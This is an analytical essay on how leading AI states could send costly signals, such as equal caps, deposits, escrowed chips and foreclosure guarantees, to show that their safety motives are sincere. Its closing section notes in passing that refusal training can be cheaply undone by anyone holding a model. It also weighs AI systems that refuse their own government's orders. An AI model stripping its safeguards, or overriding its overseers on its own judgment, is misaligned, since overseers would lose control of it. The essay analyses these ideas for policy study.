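# Costly signals that leading AI states could send to show their safety motives are sincere

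## Why a state that asks others to limit AI must prove its motive

International limits on artificial intelligence (AI) would restrict who may build the most powerful AI models, or how powerful models may become. The states best placed to propose such limits are those whose companies already build these models, so other governments have reason to question their motives. Suppose the United States proposes a treaty under which only a few licensed developers may train the strongest models. (Training produces a model by running huge amounts of data through specialised chips.) American diplomats give a safety reason: a model in careless hands could help someone build a weapon or break into a power grid, and inspectors can watch five developers more easily than fifty. The five developers that meet the conditions in the first year are all American. Brazil has no such developer but may want one in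 ten years, and its government must decide whether to believe the diplomats and sign.

The text of the treaty does little to help an outside government judge American motives. American officials who feared the models would want few developers, because each extra one is another place where something can go wrong, and officials who wanted to protect American companies would also want few, because a licence keeps newcomers out. Either group would pick the existing companies, which have the most experience with safety and also the most to lose from competition. Both groups would give the same speeches, which might be accurate in either case, since a real danger can still serve as a pretext. One government can also hold both motives, and then the outsider has to guess which it would put first if safety and advantage conflicted.

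Even if the danger is real, motive matters because a treaty leaves many questions to later decisions, such as who gets the sixth licence and whether the rules loosen once the danger recedes. The motive of the strongest member is the best guide to how it will use its influence over those decisions. The Brazilian government would therefore do well to look beyond American speeches to conduct, in cases where concern for safety and a wish to protect the American lead would produce different choices. Would the United States open its laboratories to the same inspectors? Would it let the rules lapse when a foreign company was about to qualify?

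A leading state, or incumbent, is one whose companies or agencies are at or near the front of AI development. A sceptical state is one that is asked to accept AI limits and suspects that they serve the leading state's advantage. A leading state is sincere if it seeks limits mainly to reduce the dangers of AI, and protectionist if it seeks them mainly to keep its technological lead and cites safety as the reason. China is a sceptical state towards the United States but an incumbent to most other governments. *Geopolitics of AI*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, puts the two countries "far ahead of everyone else". If Washington and Beijing agreed on limits together, the rest of the world could fairly ask both about their motives.

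### Who leads, and by how much

From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier of capability came from the United States, according to Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single index. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests models, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then one of China's strongest models, was about eight months behind the frontier. The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall capabilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which is six months older.

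Moonshot AI, another Beijing company, then released Kimi K3 in July. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, thought it had cut the gap to perhaps three to five months. The model ranked third in the world soon after its release and ninth by mid-September, after several American companies had released new models, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). In October, the state newspaper China Daily put the performance difference at around 3 percent, the lowest on record, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

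These sources measure the gap in percentages or in months, so their estimates can't be compared directly. Two of them also have a stake in the answer, since CAISI is part of the US government and China Daily belongs to the Chinese government. The sources still agree that the United States is first and China second. The estimates from 2026 put the gap at three to eight months, though it changes with each major release.

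Chips are much less evenly spread. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that at the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years. That was less than any one of the largest American cloud companies owned, and the Chinese share had fallen over time. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world total in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, by Epoch AI's count. In TIME's view, the main thing holding Chinese developers back is a shortage of chips, to which US export controls contribute, and China's ready supply of energy could become critical if the chips arrived.

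If the licensing treaty set a common ceiling on training, it would erase a lead of a few months, because Chinese developers would probably reach the ceiling within a year, provided they could get the chips. A closed list of licensed developers would instead make the lead permanent. A protectionist government in Washington would much prefer the list, so officials in Beijing can learn something about its motive from which of the two it proposes. The Brazilian government can learn less, because Brazil has few chips and no frontier developer and would be far below the ceiling in any case.

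### What makes a signal costly

A costly signal is an action that is informative because a state with the other motive would lose too much by copying it. A warranty on a used car is an example. Any dealer can say the car is sound, but a dealer who knows it is sound can also promise to pay for two years of repairs and expect to pay little. A dealer who knows the gearbox is failing would lose money on the same promise. The buyer can learn from the warranty because it would cost the second dealer more, but would learn nothing from it if both dealers could afford it.

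*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, brought this idea to AI policy. The brief, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), appears to be the first work to apply Kai Quek's four-way classification of costs to AI. Quek, a political scientist, developed the classification for international relations in general in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), adding two kinds of cost to a well-known older pair. The classification sorts costs by when the sender incurs them and whether the sender's later conduct changes the amount.

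| | Later conduct does not change the cost | Later conduct changes the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Paid at once | Sunk cost | Reducible cost |
| Paid later | Installment cost | Tying hands |

Tying hands means accepting a penalty that applies only if the sender later breaks its word. A car warranty is roughly this type of signal. In AI, the CSET researchers give the example of a public commitment to test and evaluate models. A government that then skipped the tests would lose credibility with its own voters and with other governments. A sunk cost is incurred up front, whatever the sender does later. One example is a large investment in facilities for testing AI systems, because the money is spent even if the government never acts on the results.

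The sender incurs an installment cost in the future, again whatever it does. Tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres carry this kind of cost because somebody has to keep the accounts year after year. The sender incurs a reducible cost at once but can recover it by behaving as promised. One example in the brief is investment in more interpretable models, whose inner workings people can follow. The developer spends the money first and gets some of it back if it then uses the models with the care it promised, for instance because its engineers find faults early.

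Real measures usually mix these types. Quek gives the example of an American nuclear base on an ally's soil, where construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an installment cost. AI inspections would combine the same two types, since the state would buy equipment once but have to admit inspectors every year. A government could later stop admitting the inspectors. Quek argues that a sender who could plausibly stop may need a further commitment that penalizes stopping, which amounts to tying hands as well.

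The classification sorts costs by their timing and conditions but doesn't identify who would find them heavy, which matters a good deal for sceptical states. The CSET brief lists licensing requirements for AI algorithms among the sunk costs, and they are a real expense for a company that has to comply. But the treaty in the opening example is also a licensing requirement, and a protectionist state would gladly accept it, because the rule that creates some paperwork for its companies also shuts out their competitors. A measure can therefore fit one of the four categories without being evidence of motive. To be evidence of sincerity, it would have to hurt a protectionist state more than a sincere one.

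Political scientists also first worked out these mechanisms for a different purpose, making threats, where a state wants others to believe that it will fight. A leading state that proposes AI limits has the roughly opposite task of reassuring others. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) adapts the mechanisms to that task. A state that ties its hands to reassure others arranges to suffer a loss if it attacks, rather than if it backs down. Quek's example of a reducible cost is building bomb shelters, which a state recovers through lower losses if it does go to war. For reassurance, Patell and Guest suggest placing assets in escrow, which the state gets back if it keeps its promise and forfeits if it does not.

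It is not obvious who sends the signal in AI, because private companies lead much of the work. The CSET researchers warn that these companies' interests may diverge from those of their home state, so a government may promise restraint that its companies do not want to practise. Foreign observers may not distinguish between the companies and the state. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military analysts who responded to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's superhuman program for the board game Go, by treating the company's capabilities as an extension of American state power. A promise from Washington that did not bind the companies would probably do little to convince these analysts.

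### The candidate measures, and what they could show

Five kinds of measure come up most often as possible signals. The most direct is for the leading state to put its own laboratories under the same limits and inspections it asks of others. This looks technically feasible for AI in data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that checks on such rules could be ready within a few years of serious effort, using purpose-built hardware in the data centres and a shared facility that both sides have verified. A second measure is the sunset clause, under which a restriction lapses on a set date unless the parties renew it, so that an advantage cannot last merely because no one acts to end it.

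An independent body could also set the threshold, the level of computing power or measured capability above which a limit applies, which would stop the leading state from choosing one that favours its own companies. Technology transfer would supply chips, models or know-how to states that accept the limits. Benefit-sharing is broader and covers any deliberate effort to give other countries AI resources, access to AI systems, or part of the profits. Inspection and sharing may support each other, since the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) suggests that a working verification system could make it easier to spread both the technology and its benefits.

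Any of these might be evidence about why a state wants limits. Patell and Guest address a separate question, which is how a state would use a lead if it had one. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI gave it what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way across every form of power and to keep that position indefinitely. They fear that an adversary who expected the worst might start a war to prevent it.

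A government can be sincere about AI safety and still threaten other countries. If it fears AI enough, it might conclude that it must stop everyone else from building it, by force if necessary. A protectionist government might be insincere about safety but want only export earnings. Evidence about a government's sincerity is therefore weak evidence about the threat it poses, and vice versa. Shared inspections of American laboratories would give the Brazilian government some evidence of why Washington wants a licensing treaty, but they would give Chinese generals little evidence of what Washington would do with a decisive advantage. To address that second concern, Patell and Guest propose different measures, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents in which developers define how their models should behave.

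Sceptical states will also need different amounts of proof. Patell and Guest point out that an adversary may doubt whether a decisive advantage is possible at all, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use one to destroy its rivals. An adversary with all three doubts needs only modest reassurance to hold back from war. The Brazilian government would need more reassurance to sign the licensing treaty, because it would be certain to lose the chance of an unlicensed frontier developer on the first day.

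## The view that costly self-restraint can reveal a sincere motive

Some economists and political scientists think that a government can infer another state's motive from what that state is willing to give up, but not from its speeches. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock 2023) argues that an AI company's statement of ethical principles is informative only if the companies that publish one go on to behave better than those that don't, and that publishing it does nothing to make them behave better. A sacrifice is better evidence, provided that a state motivated by protectionism rather than safety would refuse to make it.

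### Why the cost must differ

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence worked out this logic for hiring. He imagined an employer who can see how much education an applicant has but not how able the applicant is. Less able workers produce 1 unit of value and able workers produce 2. A unit of education costs a less able worker 1 and an able worker 0.5, counting time and effort as well as money. Education makes neither more productive.

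The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a certain bar and 1 to everyone else, so reaching the bar is worth 1. If the bar is 1.5 units, a less able worker would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1, and so does not get the education. An able worker would spend only 0.75 for the same gain, and so does. The employer then finds that the educated workers are the productive ones and has no reason to change the pay scale. Any bar between 1 and 2 units has this effect. Below 1 everyone gets the education, and above 2 nobody does.

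Spence's critical assumption is that education costs able workers less. If it cost everyone the same, all applicants would respond to the pay scale by getting the same amount of education, and the employer could not use it to tell them apart. Spence adds that a signal may work for some jobs and fail for others, because a person who finds education easy may be good at one job and bad at another. Similarly, a signal that a government is sincere about AI safety may reveal little about whether it is peaceful.

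For AI limits, a signal separates sincere states from protectionist ones if a sincere state loses less by sending it than it gains from being believed, while a protectionist state would lose more than it would gain. Only the sincere state then sends the signal. If both kinds would send it, they pool, and other governments learn nothing from it.

Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, stresses that a costly signal has to be costly for a hypothetical dishonest sender but need not be for an honest one. A measure that a sincere state finds painless, or even profitable, is still a good signal if it would have been too costly for a protectionist state.

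### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, being believed is worth 10 to a leading state, whether it is sincere or protectionist, because other governments would then sign its treaty and stop racing to catch up. The state considers placing its own companies under the same cap on training that it asks others to accept. Under the cap, a protectionist state would lose a lead worth 12. A sincere state would lose the same lead but also avoid a danger, which is worth 6 to it, so its net loss would be only 6. The state could instead make a flat payment, for example to an international fund for AI safety research.

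| Measure | Net result for the sincere state | Net result for the protectionist state | Who would do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cap at home | 10 − 6 = +4 | 10 − 12 = −2 | Only the sincere state |
| Flat payment of 8 | 10 − 8 = +2 | 10 − 8 = +2 | Both |
| Flat payment of 11 | 10 − 11 = −1 | 10 − 11 = −1 | Neither |

The cap distinguishes sincere states from insincere ones and the payment of 8 does not, even though the sincere state loses more from the payment than from the cap. Both kinds of state would pay anything up to 10 and neither would pay more, so no flat sum could distinguish them.

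The cap reveals a state's motive only if the value of being believed falls within a certain range. If being believed were worth 13, a protectionist state would accept the cap too, and if it were worth 5, even a sincere state would refuse. That value also depends on the audience. Yoder argues that a state has reason to reassure another only if the other could otherwise protect itself in ways that hurt the sender. China could do that to the United States by racing harder. Brazil has much less leverage, so Washington might not accept a loss of 6 to convince Brazil alone. Brazil may have to learn what it can from the signals Washington sends to Beijing.

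The example also oversimplifies by assuming that a protectionist state puts no value on safety. A government that cared mostly about its lead but valued the avoided danger at 3 would face a net cost of 9, and it would accept the cap to be believed. An observer who saw a state adopt the cap could therefore conclude only that it valued the avoided danger at more than 2. That would rule out safety being a mere pretext, but it would not prove that safety is the state's main aim.

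Political scientists have found the same kind of window when states join international institutions. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, models a state that pays an entry cost to join, after which the existing members decide whether to cooperate with it. Reliable states gain more from cooperation than unreliable ones, which will break their commitments once the others have cooperated. When the entry cost is low, unreliable states also join, at least sometimes, and when it is very high, even reliable states stay out. Martin calls the range in between, where only reliable states join, a "sweet spot". A treaty that costs its sponsor almost nothing, such as one with a cap far above any model anyone plans to train, would fall below that range.

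### From threats to reassurance

Scholars of international relations first applied Spence's idea to threats. A government that promises to defend an ally may be bluffing, and its enemy knows this. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) described two signaling mechanisms, which Quek later expanded to four. Leaders can tie their hands by making threats that voters and other domestic groups will punish them for backing down from (audience costs), or they can sink costs, for instance by mobilizing troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs.

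Later work weakened the result about bluffing. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilization is expensive but also makes the state more likely to win if war comes. Once the model includes that benefit, bluffing becomes possible. A sceptical state should therefore ask what else a leading state gains from its spending on safety. A large government data centre for testing dangerous models would be an expensive commitment to safety, but it would also give the leading state more chips.

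The political scientist Andrew Kydd built the standard theory of reassurance, which is the task facing a state that proposes AI limits. The central result of his paper *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they will take greater risks for cooperation than untrustworthy states will. His historical case is Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader whose concessions in the late 1980s helped end the Cold War.

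Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out Kydd's model with simple numbers. Two states meet twice and each time choose simultaneously whether to cooperate. Each state is either benign or hostile and does not know which the other is. A benign state gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if it exploits a cooperating partner. A hostile state gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from exploiting its partner. Either kind gets 0 if neither cooperates and loses 1 if it cooperates alone. The first meeting may have lower stakes than the second, in which case all its payoffs shrink in proportion.

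Suppose each state sees a 20 percent chance that the other is benign, and the early meeting has half the stakes of the later one. A benign state that cooperates early expects to lose 0.2 in that meeting, because its partner will probably exploit it, and to gain 0.4 later, from the cases where the partner is also benign. Its total is 0.2, compared with 0.1 if it refused to cooperate early and so destroyed any trust. A hostile state expects to gain 0.2 by exploiting its partner early. If it pretended to be benign, it would expect to lose 0.3 early and gain 0.4 later, a total of 0.1. The benign state therefore cooperates in the early meeting and the hostile one does not, so each learns whether the other is benign.

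With these payoffs and this level of trust, early cooperation separates benign states from hostile ones if the early stakes are between 40 and about 67 percent of the later ones. If the early stakes are smaller, hostile states also cooperate, since they have little to lose by pretending. If they are larger, benign states find cooperation too risky. When states trust each other less, the first steps must be smaller, but some workable range always remains, so in Kydd's theory even deeply suspicious states can reassure each other by starting small and moving on to more important matters.

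Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about each other, doubt that real governments can keep the stakes within this range. They are right that it can be narrow. If trust falls to 10 percent, the same payoffs require early stakes between 20 and 25 percent of the later ones, and no diplomat can measure the stakes of an AI agreement that finely. The model also assumes that the value of the later meeting is known, but Patell and Guest object that AI could make a state so powerful that any sacrifice it makes today would come to look trivial.

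### Giving up what a protectionist wants

Kydd's model also explains why some sacrifices are more informative than others. Both kinds of state want to be safe, so both lose equally if a partner exploits them. Only the hostile state gains from exploiting others, so when it cooperates it gives up an advantage that a benign state does not want. Yoder and Haynes list several military signals that work this way, including cutting arms, declining easy opportunities to expand, and investing mainly in defensive technology. A state that wants only security can give up the means of attack more easily than an expansionist state can.

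A leading AI state with protectionist motives wants to stay ahead and to decide who may catch up. The best signals of sincerity therefore require a state to give up some of its lead or some of that control. Washington could give up some of its lead by capping its own developers at the level it proposed for everyone else, or some of its control by letting qualified foreign companies obtain licences automatically. Spending money is a poor substitute, because losing a billion dollars would burden a protectionist government and a sincere one about equally.

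This reasoning is weaker if a sincere state values its lead, as some might. A government that is frightened of AI may trust its own laboratories more than anyone else's and want a lead so that it has time to be careful. It would then lose more than the 6 in the example by giving up that lead. If the extra loss were more than 4, it would refuse the cap and look just like a protectionist state. Sceptical states should therefore not treat every refusal as proof of bad faith.

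An observer also has to work out which concern lies behind the sacrifice. Yoder argues that this is harder when a state is offering reassurance than when it is making threats. In a dispute over territory, a state wants its rival to know which issues it cares about most, because it hopes for concessions on them. A state that wants to seem friendly would like every cooperative act to look like goodwill on the issue its audience cares about most. Suppose that the United States capped large training runs after voters complained about electricity prices. American companies would still lose their lead, but the Brazilian government would learn little about American fears of AI and could not count on the cap outlasting the high prices.

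### Reading a signal that some protectionist states also send

Real signals do not perfectly separate sincere governments from protectionist ones. A protectionist government may adopt a cap because it misjudges how much the cap will hurt it, or because it badly needs foreign trust. A sincere government may fail to get a cap through its legislature. An observer can still learn from an imperfect signal by using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

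Suppose that the Brazilian government starts out thinking there is a 30 percent chance that the United States is sincere. It also believes that 90 percent of sincere states would adopt an equal cap and that 30 percent of protectionist states would do so. If the United States adopts the cap, the probability that it is sincere becomes

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.27 / 0.48 ≈ 0.56.

Of a hundred imaginary leading states, 30 are sincere, and 27 of those adopt the cap. The other 70 are protectionist, and 21 of those adopt it too. So 27 of the 48 states with a cap are sincere. Seeing a state adopt the cap should therefore raise an observer's estimate of the chance that it is sincere from 30 percent to about 56 percent.

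The Brazilian government would learn even more from a refusal. Only three of the sincere states decline the cap, compared with 49 of the protectionist ones, so the chance that a state without a cap is sincere falls to about 6 percent. Once an equal cap is a realistic option and other governments expect sincere states to adopt it, a leading state that does nothing will seem less sincere to them.

Governments that start with different estimates of a state's sincerity will still disagree after seeing the same signal. One that began at 10 percent would move only to 25 percent. A further signal of the same strength would raise the Brazilian government's estimate from 56 to about 79 percent, but only if that signal were independent of the cap. It might well not be, since a protectionist state that had already made sacrifices to imitate one signal would have a strong reason to imitate the next.

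Whether 56 percent is enough depends on what the Brazilian government could gain and lose. In Martin's model, a state cooperates if the chance that its partner is reliable exceeds d / (b + d), where b is its gain from cooperating with a reliable partner and d is its loss if the partner breaks the deal. If the loss equals the gain, the threshold is 50 percent and the Brazilian government should sign. If the loss is twice the gain, the threshold is 67 percent and it should wait for more evidence. A signal may therefore improve Brazil's opinion of the United States without changing what Brazil does. A treaty that reduces the harm from a broken promise can help as much as a stronger signal.

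### Costs that a sincere state can earn back

In the worked example the state imposes the cap, but often a state can only promise one. A protectionist state could make the promise, gain the 10 from being believed, and quietly let its companies exceed the cap. Suppose the state must put down a deposit of 11, which it gets back only if it keeps the cap. A sincere state keeps the cap, recovers the deposit and ends up 4 ahead, as before. A protectionist state loses 1 if it breaks the promise and 2 if it keeps it, so it would rather not make the promise.

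The deposit is one of Quek's reducible costs. In Quek's theory, such a signal is more credible because the sender has already paid something and now has a new reason to follow through. Unlike a sunk cost, which reveals only what the sender wants, a reducible cost also changes what it would be sensible for the sender to do next. Quek adds that follow-through is also more likely because people tend to work harder to recover a loss than to make a gain of the same size.

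Quek identifies three ways in which a sender can recover the cost, all drawn from threats of war. The simplest is to pay in advance for part of the later action. A state that buys weapons before a war has less left to spend if the war comes. The sender can also spend on preparations that reduce the harm it would suffer from the later action. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy announced that the United States had evacuated the families of its personnel from the base at Guantanamo. The evacuation did little to improve its chances in battle but would have reduced its losses. The third way is to gain political support at home. A government that raises taxes for defence is unpopular at first, but voters may credit it with foresight if war breaks out.

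A state that promises restraint could recover its costs in similar ways. It could install inspection equipment in its own data centres before a treaty is signed, so that it would not have to pay for the equipment afterwards. It could help its companies develop products that do not depend on ever larger models, which would make a cap easier to live with. Its leaders could defend the cap to sceptical voters and hope that a successful treaty would prove them right.

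These steps are evidence of sincerity only if a protectionist state would not recover the same costs. If the treaty combined inspections with a closed list of American licensees, a protectionist government would be just as willing to install the equipment early. The refund has to depend on conduct that a protectionist would want to avoid, such as staying under the cap while a foreign rival catches up.

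Quek uses the idea to explain why states often seem to gain credibility from gestures that look low-cost. Kennedy's evacuation cost little by the standards of a nuclear crisis, but it made sense mainly for a government that was prepared to fight. In Quek's experiments, reducible costs were the only kind that raised credibility even when they were low. By contrast, observers give less weight to installment costs that are years away, so a promise to admit inspectors for the next decade may at first add less credibility than its total cost suggests.

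### The case for developing better signals

Few of these signals are ready for governments to use in AI. CSET's researchers described costly signals as a policy tool that had received little attention in public debate. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, went further and called developing credible signals an urgent priority. His essay *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, written before the US election of November 2024, set a demanding standard for what developers, companies and armed forces should be able to show.

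Under this standard, outsiders should have high confidence that an organisation will not cause a catastrophe by accident, help others cause one, or let thieves steal technology that could be used for one. They should also be confident that what it tells them about risks, safeguards and uses is complete and accurate, that it is not planning deliberate harm, and that any change of plan would become visible early enough for others to respond. Brundage judged that no pre-release testing of commercial models had yet come close to meeting this standard.

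Competition makes this urgent. A developer that cannot tell whether its rivals are being careful has a reason to neglect safety, because a less careful rival may overtake it. If developers could see one another taking precautions, they could all take more with less risk of falling behind. Rapid progress in AI leaves little time to arrange this, and the evidence is hard to produce. The same model can have harmless and harmful uses, and the information needed to show that a developer is being careful may expose trade secrets, private data or security weaknesses.

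Brundage takes some hope from arms control. The nuclear powers eventually let their adversaries inspect weapons facilities, and inspectors routinely visit chemical factories without giving away the owners' commercial secrets. The proposed plan for AI has five parts:

- Researchers and governments would work out what information shows that an AI project is benign without exposing too much else.
- Governments would keep track of computing power, so that a state could not show off a harmless project while hiding a dangerous one.
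- They would combine existing methods of verification with new ones, including a global system of rewards for whistleblowers who expose false claims.
- They would pay for research to make all of this easier.
- They would run prominent trials, modelled on the experiment in which American and Soviet scientists tested whether they could detect each other's underground nuclear explosions.

The plan would make restraint easier to see, which matters because a cap that foreign governments cannot check gives them little more evidence than a speech would. But Brundage's definition of benign deliberately leaves out economic rivalry, so AI development that merely helps one country outcompete another does not count as a danger. American laboratories could therefore meet the whole standard while the American government used licensing rules to keep Brazilian companies out. Better verification would let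 the Brazilian government confirm that the United States had accepted an equal cap, but the evidence about motive would still come from what the United States gave up by accepting it.

Brundage also concedes that decisive proof may require a state to limit its own options, and that some governments will find this loss of flexibility unacceptable.

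## The view that no affordable signal can bind a state about to gain decisive power

Costly signals are evidence of what a government wants today. Other governments also need to know how it will behave in ten or twenty years, when AI may have made it much more powerful and different people may lead it. Pessimists argue that no sacrifice a state could bear today would show them that. If they are right, a leading state could be sincere about safety and still be unable to make its promises believable.

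### Why a rising state cannot guarantee restraint

Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explains how this difficulty can lead to war. No court or police force can make a state keep its word to another. Suppose a weak state is growing stronger, but a rival could still defeat it today. To be left in peace, the weak state must offer the rival at least as much as the rival could expect to win by fighting. It can hand over only part of that now and must promise the rest for later, when it will be strong enough to refuse. Both states would prefer a guarantee to a war, as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* points out, but both know the guarantee would be worthless once the rising state was dominant. The rival may therefore attack while it still can.

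Powell also worked out how large the change in power must be. Let Δ be the coming increase in the rising state's chance of winning a war, and d the share of the disputed goods that a war would destroy. If both states care enough about the future, the rival prefers to fight when

Δ × (1 − d) > d.

If war would destroy 20 percent of what is at stake, the rival attacks when the rising state's chance of winning is about to jump by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half or more, no jump is large enough to make the rival attack.

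In Powell's model, each state already knows everything about the other, so misunderstanding does not cause their wars and a signal of motive would not prevent them. Better information can even make war more likely. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, British leaders became more certain of what Hitler wanted and less willing to concede it.

The same problem arises when states bargain over something that is itself a source of power. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights in the Six-Day War of 1967. A state that gives up strategic territory bargains from a weaker position afterwards and may face new demands. The right to develop advanced AI may be similar. If Brazil signed the licensing treaty and American AI kept improving, Brazil would have less leverage when the United States next proposed stricter terms.

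*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies this reasoning to AI that far exceeds human abilities. It argues that commitment problems add to a significant risk of pre-emptive war when one state is close to building such a system.

### Costs that shrink and aims that change

Patell and Guest identify two ways powerful AI makes commitment harder. The power shift problem is that a penalty that deters a state today may be trivial to it once AI has made it far stronger. A trillion-dollar fine would hurt the United States now but might not if AI had multiplied the size of its economy. Good behaviour today also becomes weaker evidence of how the United States will behave later, because it currently has to worry about how other powers will respond and later might not.

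The type shift problem is that a state that is sincere today may not stay sincere. Voters can replace its leaders, and leaders can change their minds. Adversaries may also expect any government to become more aggressive as it gets closer to dominance. No official has ever held that much power, so no official's record can disprove this expectation.

The power shift problem changes the result of the earlier worked example, in which a protectionist state refused an equal cap because it would give up a lead worth 12 to gain trust worth only 10. Suppose the state could instead accept the cap, wait for its rivals to relax, and break the cap when a sudden push would give it decisive power. If that breach is worth 100, the state's net result rises from 10 − 12 = −2 to 100 − 12 = +88, and it adopts the cap. The sincere state also adopts the cap, since it never plans a breach and still comes out 4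 ahead. Other governments therefore can't use adoption of the cap to distinguish the two kinds of state.

The protectionist state would adopt the cap as long as it saw more than a 12 percent chance that its plan would succeed, even if failure left it with nothing in return for the 12. A larger payment would not solve the sincere state's problem, because only a flat payment of more than 100 would deter the protectionist state, and the sincere state gains just 10 from being believed.

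For the type shift problem, Patell and Guest take a rival that believes the United States is restrained today but sees a probability p that it will turn aggressive before it gains a decisive advantage. War now would cost the rival c, and the loss of its independence later would cost it L. The rival holds back only if p × L is no greater than c, or

p ≤ c / L.

If losing its independence would be ten times as bad as war, the rival can tolerate at most a 10 percent chance of losing it. Several elections during the wait could push the risk above that limit. If each of the next two had a 6 percent chance of bringing an aggressive government to power, the combined chance would be nearly 12 percent.

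### What each kind of cost can achieve

Patell and Guest test Quek's four kinds of cost in a simple game. The United States is either restrained or aggressive, and only its own government knows which. The United States sends a signal with a cost of m. A rival then decides whether to start a preventive war, which costs each side c. If the rival holds back, the United States gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it to end the rival's independence. An aggressive United States gains V by doing so, and a restrained one gains nothing. The table gives the final result for an aggressive United States when the rival holds back.

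| Kind of cost | If it keeps its promise | If it breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | −m | V − m |
| Installment cost | −m | V − m |
| Tying hands | 0 | V − m |
| Reducible cost | 0 | V − m |

An aggressive government gains V by breaking its promise, however large a sunk or installment cost m is, because it bears m either way. These costs also don't reveal its motive. If war would cost 20 and the prize is 100, a restrained government would sacrifice up to 20 to prevent the war. An aggressive one would sacrifice up to 120, because peace also gives it the chance to win the prize. It would therefore copy any sacrifice a restrained government would make. This reverses Spence's job market model, because the state with the worse motive is willing to sacrifice more.

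Tying hands and reducible costs can make an aggressive government keep its promise if m is at least as large as V, which is 100 in this example. The rival would then be safe, but it would still not know which kind of government it faced, because both kinds would make the promise and keep it. They would act differently only in the unusual case where an aggressive government was so afraid of leaving its advantage unused that it preferred an immediate war to making a promise it would have to keep.

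A penalty larger than the prize would also reduce the type shift problem, since it would restrain new leaders as well as old ones. But the usual penalty for breaking a promise is a loss of reputation, and Patell and Guest doubt that it could be large enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained by it. Foreign governments punish broken promises in later dealings, but a state with a decisive advantage might no longer need anything from them. The loss of reputation would still matter somewhat, because American leaders might prefer a rich and admired country to one that rules by force, but Patell and Guest think this is probably too little to make the promise credible.

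Congress could raise the penalty at home by requiring presidents to consult it before any attack. But a law worded like a bill introduced in 2014 might not apply to a first strike with weapons derived from AI. That bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and such a strike might involve no soldiers and end much sooner.

Reducible costs do better in principle because the penalty is losing something the state has already handed over, which does not depend on voters being angry or on foreign governments having leverage. The difficulty is finding something valuable enough to hand over.

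### Chips held abroad as a deposit

Patell and Guest's main example of a reducible cost is escrow, in which an independent third party holds American assets. If the assets had a fixed return date, the United States could wait until it got them back and then attack. The assets should therefore be something the owner can leave abroad indefinitely and still use, and AI chips might qualify. The United States would house many chips in a country over which it had little control and run its models on them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy them.

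Alternatively, the third party could return the deposit some years after the United States reached an agreed level of AI capability. Rivals could use those years to catch up or to negotiate a new international order.

Setting the size of the deposit is harder, because a sum large enough to matter to a country with powerful AI might be more than Congress would approve today. Patell and Guest suggest a deposit that grows with the American economy, or one made up of things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. They also admit that a country strong enough to overwhelm its rival might take its chips back by force. The host could make this harder by destroying the chips as soon as it noticed an attack, so that the United States would have to strike the rival and the host at the same time.

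The governments would also need some confidence in the hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a related kind of data centre, perhaps in a neutral country, that both sides trust to check each other's AI work. Any of the many companies in the chip supply chain might have built in a hidden weakness, and ruling this out could take years of collaboration. An escrow site might need less trust, because the host only has to be able to seize the chips or switch them off. But American officials would have good reason to hesitate before running their best models on machines that a foreign government could reach. Patell and Guest themselves think the United States is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today.

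### Guarantees that remove the option of abuse

No penalty is necessary if a state cannot break its promise. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for an action that makes a later abuse of power impossible or extremely difficult. The United States might build AI systems that lack certain abilities, such as designing decisive new weapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks. Or it might build systems that have these abilities but refuse to use them, even if the American government orders it. Rivals who were sure of such a guarantee would no longer need to fear a change of leaders or of power.

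Patell and Guest list several reasons why they could not be sure:

- Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse requests reliably, and anyone who holds a copy of a model can cheaply undo its training to refuse.
- Rivals would have to rule out secret systems as well as check the known ones, which might mean tracking much of the computing power in the United States.
- A model that refused to design weapons could still contribute to research that made new weapons possible.
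- AI systems help to build their successors, so each generation would have to pass the guarantee on to the next.

A method that solved the last problem would itself be dangerous. Developers might be unable to correct a mistake in a model's goals, and a malicious government could use the method to make its own principles permanent.

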